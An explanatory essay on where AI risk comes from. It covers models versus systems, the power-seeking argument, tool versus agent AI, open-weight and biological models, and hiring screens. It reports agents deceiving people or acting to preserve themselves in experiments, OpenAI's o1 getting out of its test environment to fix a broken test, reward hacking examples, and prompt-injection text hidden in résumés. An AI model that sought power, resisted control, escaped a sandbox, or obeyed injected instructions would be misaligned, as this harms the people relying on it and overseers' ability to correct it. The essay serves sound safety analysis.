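# How architecture, inputs, outputs and deployment context determine the risk of an AI system

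## Models, components, systems and risk

The risk of an AI system depends on how likely it is to do harm and how bad that harm would be. Part of the risk comes from the system's model, which turns an input such as a picture or a question into an answer. The rest comes from the model's inputs, the people and machines that act on its answers, and the setting in which the system is used. For example, an image classifier that mistakes an umbrella for a rifle can do more harm if its label sets off an alarm in a school than if it only mislabels a photograph.

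Safety engineers have studied risk of this kind since about 1950, when space flight and some military technology made it pressing. They examine a product in the setting where people will use it. Research on the safety of large AI models is much younger, and the researchers mostly examine a model before anyone has decided what it will be used for. They check, for instance, whether it could escape human control or help somebody make a bioweapon. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the work on models "upstream" and the work on products in use "downstream".

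The two communities sometimes use the same words differently. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI developers now say "safety" when they mean alignment (steering a model towards the goals people intend) or the control of dangerous capabilities. In the older engineering sense, safety means keeping a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, even when the system does exactly what its designers wanted. From here on, "safety" has this older meaning.

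### Models, components and AI systems

A model is a function that turns an input into an output. Programmers can write one by hand, but most current models are trained. In training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples or score well on some measure. The model in a spam filter takes the text of an email and returns a score. It is a narrow classifier, meaning it sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels for one task. The models behind chatbots are general-purpose, meaning they can do many different things, including things their deployer never planned for.

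An AI system is one or more models together with the software, data sources, tools, people and procedures that put them to use. For example, an email service with a spam filter fetches the message, passes the text to the model, compares the score with a cut-off and moves the message to a folder. A component is any part of the system with its own inputs and outputs, whether or not it uses AI, so the model and the few lines of code that move the message are both components.

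The line between an AI model and an AI system is hard to draw. The OECD's *What is AI?* describes a model as a core component of an AI system that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs, but leaves open which other components count as core. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary unclear nearly everywhere. For neural networks, they propose a more precise definition, in which the model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, and everything else either belongs to the rest of the system or passes through it. In a chatbot, the weights are part of the model, while the operator's standing instructions and any database the chatbot searches are other parts of the system. The user's question is an input that passes through the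 system.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it can determine who is prosecuted. In the AlienChat dispute in China, which Sun and colleagues recount, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot application of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components outside the model had led it to produce the material.

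Sun and colleagues define a system as models, an interface, and the configuration that connects them. Safety engineers usually include the operators too. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of finding hazards, let the analyst choose the system's boundary and advise including whatever the designers have some control over. That seems better for questions of risk, since designers can often change what operators see and are supposed to do.

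### Two meanings of "architecture"

Machine-learning researchers use "architecture" to mean the kind of model inside a system, such as a decision tree or a transformer (the type of neural network behind most chatbots), while engineers use it to mean how the parts of the system fit together. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook has a version of the engineer's sense, which Sun and colleagues write as an equation: agent = architecture + program. Here the architecture consists of sensors, a computing device and actuators (the parts that act on the world, such as a motor), and the program that makes the decisions is separate. Since "architecture" can refer to something within the model or to the hardware around it, the terms "model architecture" and "system architecture" are useful for distinguishing the two.

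System architecture matters for risk because a model, whatever its internal design, only computes outputs. A game-playing model assigns a probability to each possible move, and other software makes the move. "The capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model," Sun and colleagues write, disagreeing with a 2022 OECD document that described models as interacting with their environments. The model's architecture still affects which mistakes are likely and how easy they are to foresee, but how far a mistake can spread depends on how the system's components are connected.

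### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is injury, death, damage or any other loss that the people with a stake in a system would not accept, such as a patient's death from an overdose. Leveson and Thomas use the term "loss" instead and include leaked data, a failed mission and a ruined reputation.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions around the system are bad enough. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate, which may harm nobody if a nurse notices in time. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear power plant, where whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how near the closest city is. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have had no say in where the city stands, but they can do something about the release, so they treat the release as the hazard. Leveson and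 Thomas also require that a hazard be a state the system never needs to enter. An aircraft in flight can crash, but flight is not a hazard because an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in roughly this way in the discussion *AI Risk Management*, though her definition also covers good consequences. A pump that gives the wrong dose once in a million infusions poses little risk when it is delivering saline, but much more when it is delivering morphine.

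The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them, but people do not always judge risks that way. Khlaaf and Myers West recall a comparison by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for one day each. Yet the single long disability is a greater loss to society on what Starr called an individual scale of value. A figure for risk therefore includes a judgement about severity that measurement alone cannot supply.

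### Reliability and safety

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. NIST uses nearly the same definition, which it takes from an international standard. Both definitions measure a component against its specification, whereas safety concerns what happens to people and things. Khlaaf and Myers West quote a standard that defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

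A reliable component can still cause trouble. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines, the movement of the ferries triggered the devices. Every device worked as specified, but the cars could not leave the decks, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. A column in Communications of the ACM cites guidance software that was perfectly safe in the Ariane 4 launcher but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

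Systems that are unreliable but safe are also common. Jeffrey Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of an application from a television comedy that only decides whether an object is a hot dog. Mistaking a bratwurst for a hot dog injures no one, and because the system can output only two labels, a far more capable model in its place could do no more damage. Dulac and colleagues use thephrase "unreliable but safe" for the behaviour of operators who prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, by contrast, operators contributed to the accident by following their training.

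A component can have hazards of its own. A valve with sharp edges can cut whoever handles it, as the column in Communications of the ACM acknowledges. Snover therefore goes a little too far in concluding that only systems can be safe or unsafe. But the column argues that a component's own hazards are rarely the ones people worry about. The valve's sharp edges have no bearing on whether it will help to release toxic gas from a chemical plant, which depends on the rest of the plant.

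Software can contribute to accidents even when it meets its specification. In the column, an engineer reports having seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, none of which came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The requirements themselves were wrong or incomplete. These are one engineer's cases, and they involve software that people wrote to a specification. A trained classifier has no complete written specification of what counts as a weapon or a tumour, only examples and a target error rate, so it can be hard to say whether a given mistake is a broken part or a bad requirement.

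### Role, deployment context and guarantee

The risk a component poses depends partly on its role, meaning what the rest of the system does with its output. The system can ignore the output, consult it, follow it or execute it. A credit score has one role when a bank officer reads it alongside the rest of an application, and a different role when software automatically refuses the loan if the score is below a set threshold.

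Deployment context is the place, people, stakes, scale and rules in which a system operates. The column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but more dangerous to fire in the mall. McDermid and colleagues compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so the designers limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

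Role and context often change together, which makes them easy to confuse. Snover imagines moving the hot dog model, unchanged, into a rural emergency room, where it recommends diagnoses without physician oversight. The context changes because the stakes are higher. The model's role also changes, because nobody reviews its output before patients are treated. A hospital could have a physician review the diagnoses, which would reverse the change of role but not the change of context.

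A guarantee is a statement that a component behaves in a given way whenever its stated assumptions hold. A smoke detector's maker might promise an alarm within thirty seconds of smoke reaching the sensor if the battery has charge and the room is above freezing. Safety engineers write guarantees for whole systems that are conditional in much the same way. They use evidence to argue that a system's risk is acceptable for one stated use in one stated setting, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a safety case. A regulator may rely on that argument to approve the system, but the argument does not show that the risk is acceptable in other settings.

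### A camera that looks for weapons

Suppose a company sells a narrow classifier for security cameras. It takes in a short video clip and computes a score for how much the clip looks like the weapon footage in its training data. If the score passes a threshold, it outputs "weapon"; otherwise, it outputs "no weapon". The figures for this imaginary product are round numbers.

Two figures describe the classifier's errors. Its sensitivity, the share of clips containing a weapon that it flags, is 95%, so it misses about 50 of every 1,000 such clips. Its false-alarm rate, the share of clips without a weapon that it flags anyway, is 0.1%, or about one in every 1,000 such clips. The chance that a particular flag is correct depends on both figures and on how often weapons appear in front of the camera.

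The 95% and the 0.1% both depend on the threshold and describe the model at only one setting. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier catch more weapons but also raise more false alarms, and raising it reduces both. Because a person sets the threshold after training, it is part of the system under Sun and colleagues' definition. The company guarantees both figures for footage similar to its test footage.

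A film archive buys the classifier and uses it to label old reels in a search index, so that researchers can find scenes with guns. The archive could tolerate much higher error rates, because a false alarm only sends a researcher to a scene with a walking stick, and a miss only leaves a western out of the results.

A school connects the same classifier to the cameras at its entrance. When the classifier flags a clip, a guard sees it on a screen and decides whether to raise the alarm. The system now includes the guard, which adds factors the company never tested, including how many screens the guard has to watch, how long the shift has lasted, and how many of the last fifty flags turned out to be umbrellas.

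Another school has no guard and connects the model's flag directly to the door locks. A false alarm locks in several hundred pupils, which is a hazard in the strict sense because they come to harm if the building is also on fire. A miss leaves the doors open to an armed visitor. Even a correct flag can make things worse if the doors lock with the armed person already inside. The model has the same parameters as in the archive, and its miss rate of one weapon in twenty is exactly what its maker specified.

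The risk may come from AI in general, from certain types of AI, or from the role that people give a model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, safety questions are meaningless without a specified context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, defends the view that some protective measures belong in the model.

The other question is how much of a maker's guarantee, such as the company's, still holds when a narrow classifier or any other component becomes part of a larger system.

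## Whether the risk lies in AI in general, in certain types, or in the system around them

There are three main views about where the risk of AI comes from. The capability view is that it comes from general, goal-directed ability, so a capable enough system is dangerous whatever its owner uses it for. The type view is that only some kinds of AI are dangerous and that developers could build other kinds instead. The system view, which Narayanan and Kapoor defend, is that risk depends on the system around a model and on what people do with the model. Each view rests on several premises, some much weaker than others.

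### General, goal-directed capability

The capability view starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. For example, having more money and staying alive would help both someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win an election. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012, arguing that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such intermediate goals because they raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. The usual examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and preventing changes to one's goals.

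Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example from Atari video games in which avoiding death helps both an agent rewarded for finishing the game and an agent rewarded for exploring. Turner defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Power in this sense is useful almost by definition, so the more important question is what AI systems will do to get it.

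The argument applies only to some AI systems. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, limits it to systems with three properties:

- advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion
- agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world
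- strategic awareness, meaning that its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the board. A thermostat does not plan at all. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it selects its output to promote some objective. A system could qualify without a robot body, even if it only answers questions. So even the capability view is not about AI in general, since it excludes spam filters and weapon classifiers.

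For systems that do have the three properties, the intended use may offer little protection, even when it is admirable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system whose operators ask it to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Carlsmith compares losing control of such a system with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a planning system might also resist the cleanup. Safety engineers usually assume that a component will stay in the role they give it, an assumption that would fail for a system that worked to change its role.

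As a claim about where risk comes from, the capability view has four premises:

1. Developers will build and deploy systems with all three properties.
2. Power would help those systems towards most of the goals they might have.
3. Some of them will seek power on a scale that is catastrophic for people.
4. Restrictions on what the systems can do will fail to stop them.

The prediction that developers will build such systems looks more plausible now than in 2021. Carlsmith expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for work such as running a company, and thought training might produce them as by-products. But he was cautious, because people had expected computers to need high-level planning to write code or play the video game StarCraft, and it was unclear whether the systems that could do these things planned in that way. Agents have since become ordinary products. *The 2025 AI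 Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 highly agentic systems in wide use. Language models can also discuss what would happen if somebody tried to switch them off, which is one of Carlsmith's rough tests of strategic awareness. However, a system meets his condition only if it uses such knowledge in its plans.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used decision theory to examine the claim that power helps with many different goals. He concluded that it contains some truth but may not predict much, partly because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. Whether a fortune or a medical degree gives someone more power, for example, depends on what that person wants to do. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so the claim is strongest for systems far more powerful than today's.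 Goals with a short deadline give less reason to accumulate power. Carlsmith accepts this, but he expects people to want AI for long jobs such as managing factories.

The biggest gap in the argument is between finding power useful and seeking it on a catastrophic scale. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Robbing a bank is itself far less extreme than seeking permanent control over humanity. Defenders of the argument usually fill the gap with misalignment, meaning goals that people did not intend or would not want, and they have real examples of it. An agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes were visible learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned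 to open chests with keys, went on to collect keys and ignore the chests.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but argues that nobody has shown the misalignment will be severe enough. For example, a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He adds that many examples of misalignment come from very simple systems, and that language models are better at understanding what people mean. When he gave Russell's cancer task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

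Thorstad seems right that the inference has a gap, but the GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match its behaviour when carrying out a task. Carlsmith also notes that a system could understand very well what people want and still have other objectives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which AI agents deceived people or acted to preserve themselves although no operator had given them that goal. These experiments support a mild version of the premise, but none comes near the disempowerment of humanity, so they do not settle whether the catastrophic version is true.

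Whether restrictions would hold depends on the system as well as the model. Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor who mainly wants money for himself, and whose employer pays him and keeps him away from the company's bank account. That is normally enough, unless he is a very good hacker. Similarly, a computer without internet access rules out some kinds of hacking. So deployment context matters on the capability view too, but it protects less as capability grows.

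In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) by 2070 at about 5%. A year later, he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures are his own rough estimates, based on a chain of six uncertain premises.

### Building a different type of AI

If the danger comes from planning agents, developers could build "tool AI" instead, as Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in the early 2010s. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, quotes his proposal. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to accept, change or ignore. An agent could do the same calculation and then drive the car. Since tool and agent differ only in the last step, the same model could serve as either, depending on what the rest of the system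 does with its output.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops a similar idea on a larger scale. It replaces the single superintelligent agent with comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each do a particular job, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. One of these services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do everything an all-purpose agent might do.

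Drexler thought this arrangement would be easier to control than the classic self-improving agent, whose development happens out of sight inside one opaque system. In his scheme, the systems that develop AI are separate from the products. Engineers can test each component, reuse the reliable ones, limit what information each one gets, and have independent systems check one another's work for faults. Some services could be agents, as long as their tasks were bounded. He saw no practical reason to also build general, self-modifying agents, which he wrote "offer no compelling value".

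Bengio and colleagues propose a general system without agency, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use the theories to answer questions with probabilities. The underlying rule comes from Bayesian statistics:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum includes every theory, weighted by its probability. Suppose two theories of a disease fit the evidence, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If a drug has a 90% chance of working under the more likely theory and a 20% chance under the other, the system should put the drug's overall chance of working at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A system that followed the rule would give this answer whether or not it suited anybody's purposes.

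Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals. To keep it from acquiring them, its developers would train it on a fixed objective that does not depend on the real-world effects of its answers. They could also ask it about an imagined world in which it does not exist. Otherwise its forecast of an election, for instance, might come true by influencing the result.

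The type view needs four premises as well:

1. Catastrophic risk comes from agency, and not from knowledge or skill alone.
2. AI without agency can do most of the work that people want from AI.
3. Developers and users will choose it over agents.
4. It will stay non-agentic when people use it.

Branwen's essay answers Karnofsky and predates Drexler's report, but it bears on both. He gives an economic reason to doubt that people will stay with tools. If a human reviewer takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. As the algorithm improves, a firm gains more by removing the reviewer. Branwen describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. The human partners added a good deal at first, but from about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes.

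He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also choose only to report its findings, so it should always be able to do at least as well as a tool. This last step assumes that the agent has learned to recognize when acting does not help, which is far from guaranteed.

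The agents of 2026 support the economic argument. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes 30 systems, even though it covers only the most widely used ones. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies build agents because their users want them. By 2023 Drexler too thought that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that companies would probably build them, though he still saw little need for them.

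The record on intelligence is more mixed. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text from a fixed collection, which involves no action in the world. Developers then trained them further to carry out tasks and connected them to software that executes their outputs. The same model can answer questions in a chat window and run a long programming job. Companies have therefore made agents out of something much like Karnofsky's tools, and the difference between the two is often in the system around the model.

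The success of these products does not show that they have the kind of objectives Carlsmith worries about. The Index uses words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, not to attribute intentions to the systems. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers more direct evidence, including a case in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But the testers had given o1 a task and the means to act, so the case shows unexpected initiative in an agent rather than a passive tool becoming an agent.

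Keeping a non-agentic system non-agentic would also be hard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could ask Scientist AI how to achieve some goal, carry out the advice, feed back the result and ask again. The user and the system would then form an agent together, and a short program could replace the user. Drexler admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

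In an example from Carlsmith, designers deliberately combine several models to automate the work of a chief executive. One model proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system pursues long-term earnings even though no single model does, so a regulator who checked each model separately for agency would not find any.

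One part of Bengio and colleagues' proposal, using Scientist AI as a guardrail, survives these objections. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. This use assumes that people will build agents anyway. It requires accurate probabilities, however, and the method for bringing them ever closer to the correct values with more computing power is still a research plan.

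### The system and its use

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* supports the system view with examples in which the harm depends on context the model lacks. A phishing email is meant to trick somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may only mention an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. The paper also discusses disinformation, citing research which found that true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

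Their argument has three steps:

1. Whether a model's output does harm depends mostly on facts outside the model.
2. The model has no access to those facts.
3. Changes to the model therefore cannot reliably separate harmful from harmless uses, and most of the protection has to come from elsewhere.

For phishing, the protection would come from email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well against emails that people write.

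Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to the claim that harm depends on outside facts. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, extends the argument to harms that nobody intends. His examples include social media recommender systems that succeed in keeping people's attention and spread misinformation in the process, and a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower if they had attended women's colleges. Terren blames the way employers used the hiring tool more than any technical failure. But the tool had learned its bias from past hiring decisions, and a test of the model alone could have revealed it.

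The claim that the model lacks the relevant facts was more accurate in 2024, when a typical chatbot received only what its user typed. An agent with a browser and a mailbox may read both the email and the page it links to. This extra context should help with careless users and clumsy fraudsters, but a competent fraudster can still give the email to one system and the web page to another.

It does not follow that changing the model is pointless. A measure can be worth having even if it sometimes stops harmless uses or lets harmful ones through. Suppose that a fraction p of the requests in some category are harmful, that refusing a harmful one prevents an average loss of H, and that refusing a harmless one gives up an average benefit of B. Refusing the whole category does more good than harm if

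pH > (1 − p)B

If one email request in 10,000 comes from a fraudster, refusing them all makes sense only if preventing one phishing email does as much good as helping to write about 10,000 legitimate ones. The balance may be different for nude images. A model cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider refusing all such requests a worthwhile trade-off, and many developers do this. The comparison should count only the harm that a refusal prevents, which is small if the user can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

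This fits Cullen O'Keefe's reply that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment context, and that developers have to decide case by case. The dispute is partly about emphasis, since Narayanan and Kapoor also see some use in work on models.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that developers can make each component less hazardous without reducing the harm people suffer. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the US government spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans because a levee had failed, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends starting from the harm and working back to where someone could prevent it, which will sometimes be the model.

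### Models that anyone can download

Models with downloadable weights are a good test of this dispute because the developer has no control over their later deployment context. The company that hosts a closed model can look for patterns of misuse across hundreds of requests and close the account responsible, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is far easier than building safety into the model itself. The developer of a downloadable model cannot do this, and cannot recall copies once they are released. Anyone with a copy can modify it, connect it to whatever they choose, and run it where nobody is watching.

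The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that nearly all the defences in an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, assume that malicious people cannot get hold of a model's weights.

This partly supports O'Keefe, because the developer's last chance to reduce the risk comes before release, when there is little to change except the model and the decision to publish it. It also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because a refusal that any skilled user can remove is a weak safeguard, and society will need defences that work whatever the model does. The model's capability carries over into every later context, at least until somebody improves it. A developer who cannot know the context has to consider the worst plausible one, and for that purpose it makes sense to assess the model on its own.

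Narayanan and Kapoor would count only the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. In 2024 they considered that added risk low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for nonconsensual sexual images. The judgement on vulnerabilities is now out of date, because models have become much better at finding them.

Recent proposals mostly avoid treating all open models alike. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports openness where people can manage the risks, along with public investment in preparing for misuse. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter conditions for more capable models. Both proposals call for judging a model's capability before release and basing the decision on how well society can cope with the risks.

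### Biological models that are narrow and hazardous

Some specialised biological models could help a person do very serious harm, which challenges the idea that narrow AI is safe. Models of this kind predict the shapes of proteins, propose new proteins or genetic sequences, or search for molecules that might make good medicines. They do not hold conversations, pursue goals or contain information about human affairs, so they lack two of Carlsmith's three properties. They would also fit among Drexler's services.

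In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that a model for finding medicines could also propose large numbers of highly toxic molecules. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. The knowledge that helps chemists avoid toxic molecules can also be used to design them, so the same knowledge makes the model both useful and hazardous.

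Assessments since then have taken the risk seriously, but not all have been alarming. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that the available tools could help design simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch. Part of that conclusion was out of date by September 2025, when a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that biological AI models had designed working genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people.

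RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools for their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They put 13 in the highest category of concern, and eight of those were fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone who uses a chatbot to help make a weapon would still have to obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory without getting infected, and find a way to spread the result. Their argument applies at least as well to a model that only designs sequences or molecules, so most people with access to such a model could probably do little damage with it. The argument is weaker for an expert with a laboratory, who may lack only the design.

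The laboratory and the person's intentions matter, as the system view predicts, but so do the model's capabilities, which developers can sometimes change. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model of genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. This safeguard is part of the model, so unlike user monitoring, it remains in place after someone downloads the model, although further training could weaken it.

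A narrow model is not necessarily safe, partly because a model can be narrow in its subject without being narrow in its range of outputs. The weapon classifier for security cameras is narrow in both, because it deals with one kind of picture and can return only two labels. A model that designs proteins covers one subject, but it can return far too many different sequences for anyone to check them all in advance. Carlsmith similarly argues that a planning system skilled only at hacking or only at biology would be less dangerous than one skilled at everything, but could still be very dangerous.

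This means agency cannot be the only property that makes a model hazardous. The type view can still hold as a claim about losing control of AI, which is how Bengio and colleagues mainly use it. They say Scientist AI would need further protection against misuse.

### Factual disagreements and different kinds of harm

Much of the disagreement between the three views arises because their proponents are concerned with different harms. Carlsmith writes about AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about people who misuse AI, and Terren about institutions that do damage with systems that work as designed. A person can consistently believe that the risk of phishing depends almost entirely on context and that a strategically aware agent with bad objectives would be dangerous in nearly any context. The phishing example is therefore not evidence against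 instrumental convergence. Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence likewise gives no reason to worry less about biological models.

Other disagreements are factual. Researchers could learn more about whether capable agents seek power by observing what they do when they have the opportunity than by asking a chatbot about hypothetical cases. They could also build non-agentic systems and compare their performance with that of agents. Experiments could measure how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do, though the answer will vary by type of misuse and change as models improve.

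Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof, and more evidence may narrow this disagreement but will not settle it. Thorstad thinks the catastrophic version of instrumental convergence is a strong claim that needs an equally strong argument, and he has not found one. Bengio and colleagues think that when the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, the people who want to build the technology should first show that it is safe. The two sides could agree on every experimental result so far and still disagree about whether companies should keep building more capable agents.

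## Architecture: how the kind of model inside changes the risk

Suppose a hospital receives 2,000 applications for nursing jobs and wants software to pick the 200 that a recruiter will read. Four kinds of model could do the picking:

- a written list of rules, such as "reject anyone without a nursing licence"
- a logistic regression, which scores each applicant by adding up weighted facts such as years of experience
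- a language model that the hospital has fine-tuned, or trained further, on its past hiring decisions
- the same language model with a memory, where it keeps notes on earlier applicants and on how recruiters reacted

The applicants, the recruiter and the stakes stay the same, so differences in risk come from what is doing the picking. (The memory is strictly part of the system around the model, but it changes the model's answers.)

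| | Can people fully specify and inspect it? | Can text in an application act as an instruction? | Does it change during use? | What else can it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| Logistic regression | Yes, though the weights come from data | No | Only if somebody retrains it | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned language model | No | Yes | Only if somebody retrains or replaces it | Much of what it could do before, such as translating or writing code |
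| Language model with memory | No, though people can read the notes | Yes, and the text may end up in the notes | Yes | The same, and it can carry information from one applicant to the next |

### From written rules to learned weights

A programmer can work out in advance what the rule list will do with any application. Bad rules can still do harm. A rule against two-year gaps in employment would turn away many mothers, and a rule that looks for "registered nurse" would miss somebody who wrote "RN". Applicants can pad their CVs with the right keywords, but the worst result is an undeserved "accept".

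A logistic regression turns a weighted sum, s, into a probability. A very small one might look like this, where the certificate and the career gap each count as 1 if the applicant has one and 0 otherwise:

s = −2 + 0.3 × years of experience + 1.2 × certificate − 0.8 × career gap

P(interview) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A nurse with five years of experience, a certificate and a career gap gets s = −0.1 and a probability of about 48%. Without the gap, the probability would be 67%. This model doesn't have the rule list's hard cut-offs, so more experience can make up for the gap.

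The new hazard is that the training algorithm derived the penalty for career gaps from earlier recruiters' decisions, without anyone choosing it. This can happen with any model trained on past decisions, as it did with the hiring tool that marked down graduates of women's colleges. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) describes a British medical school whose system also learned bias from its training data. In a model with three weights, an auditor can at least see the penalty and delete it. Some bias may remain, because another fact, such as part-time work, can stand in for the gap.

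### From weights to a language model

The language model reads the application itself, so it can recognize that "RN" means registered nurse and give credit for experience that nobody thought to put in a formula. But no auditor can determine its hiring policy by inspecting billions of parameters, so the hospital has to test the model to find out what the policy is.

The results of such tests may not hold for newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 language models for racial bias with 24,024 paired job postings per model, a method borrowed from field experiments on human employers. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models. A hospital that had adjusted its scores to correct for an older model's bias could therefore make the bias worse by updating the model.

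Text in the application can now also work as an instruction. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), the candidate can steer the result if any of the text reaches the model as an instruction rather than as material to judge. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés and found hidden text meant to influence the screening in about 1%. More than 90% of that text was only keywords or invented experience, which could also fool a rule list. By those figures, fewer than about 200 of the résumés contained explicit instructions, which are the part of the problem specific to language models.

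### Adding a memory

If an agent has a memory, a recruiter can correct a mistake once and expect the correction to last, but the agent's mistakes can last too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "memory bias" for an inference that an agent draws once about a person, such as "likely low income", and carries into every later interaction. The person may have no way to correct the inference, because it was never in any official record.

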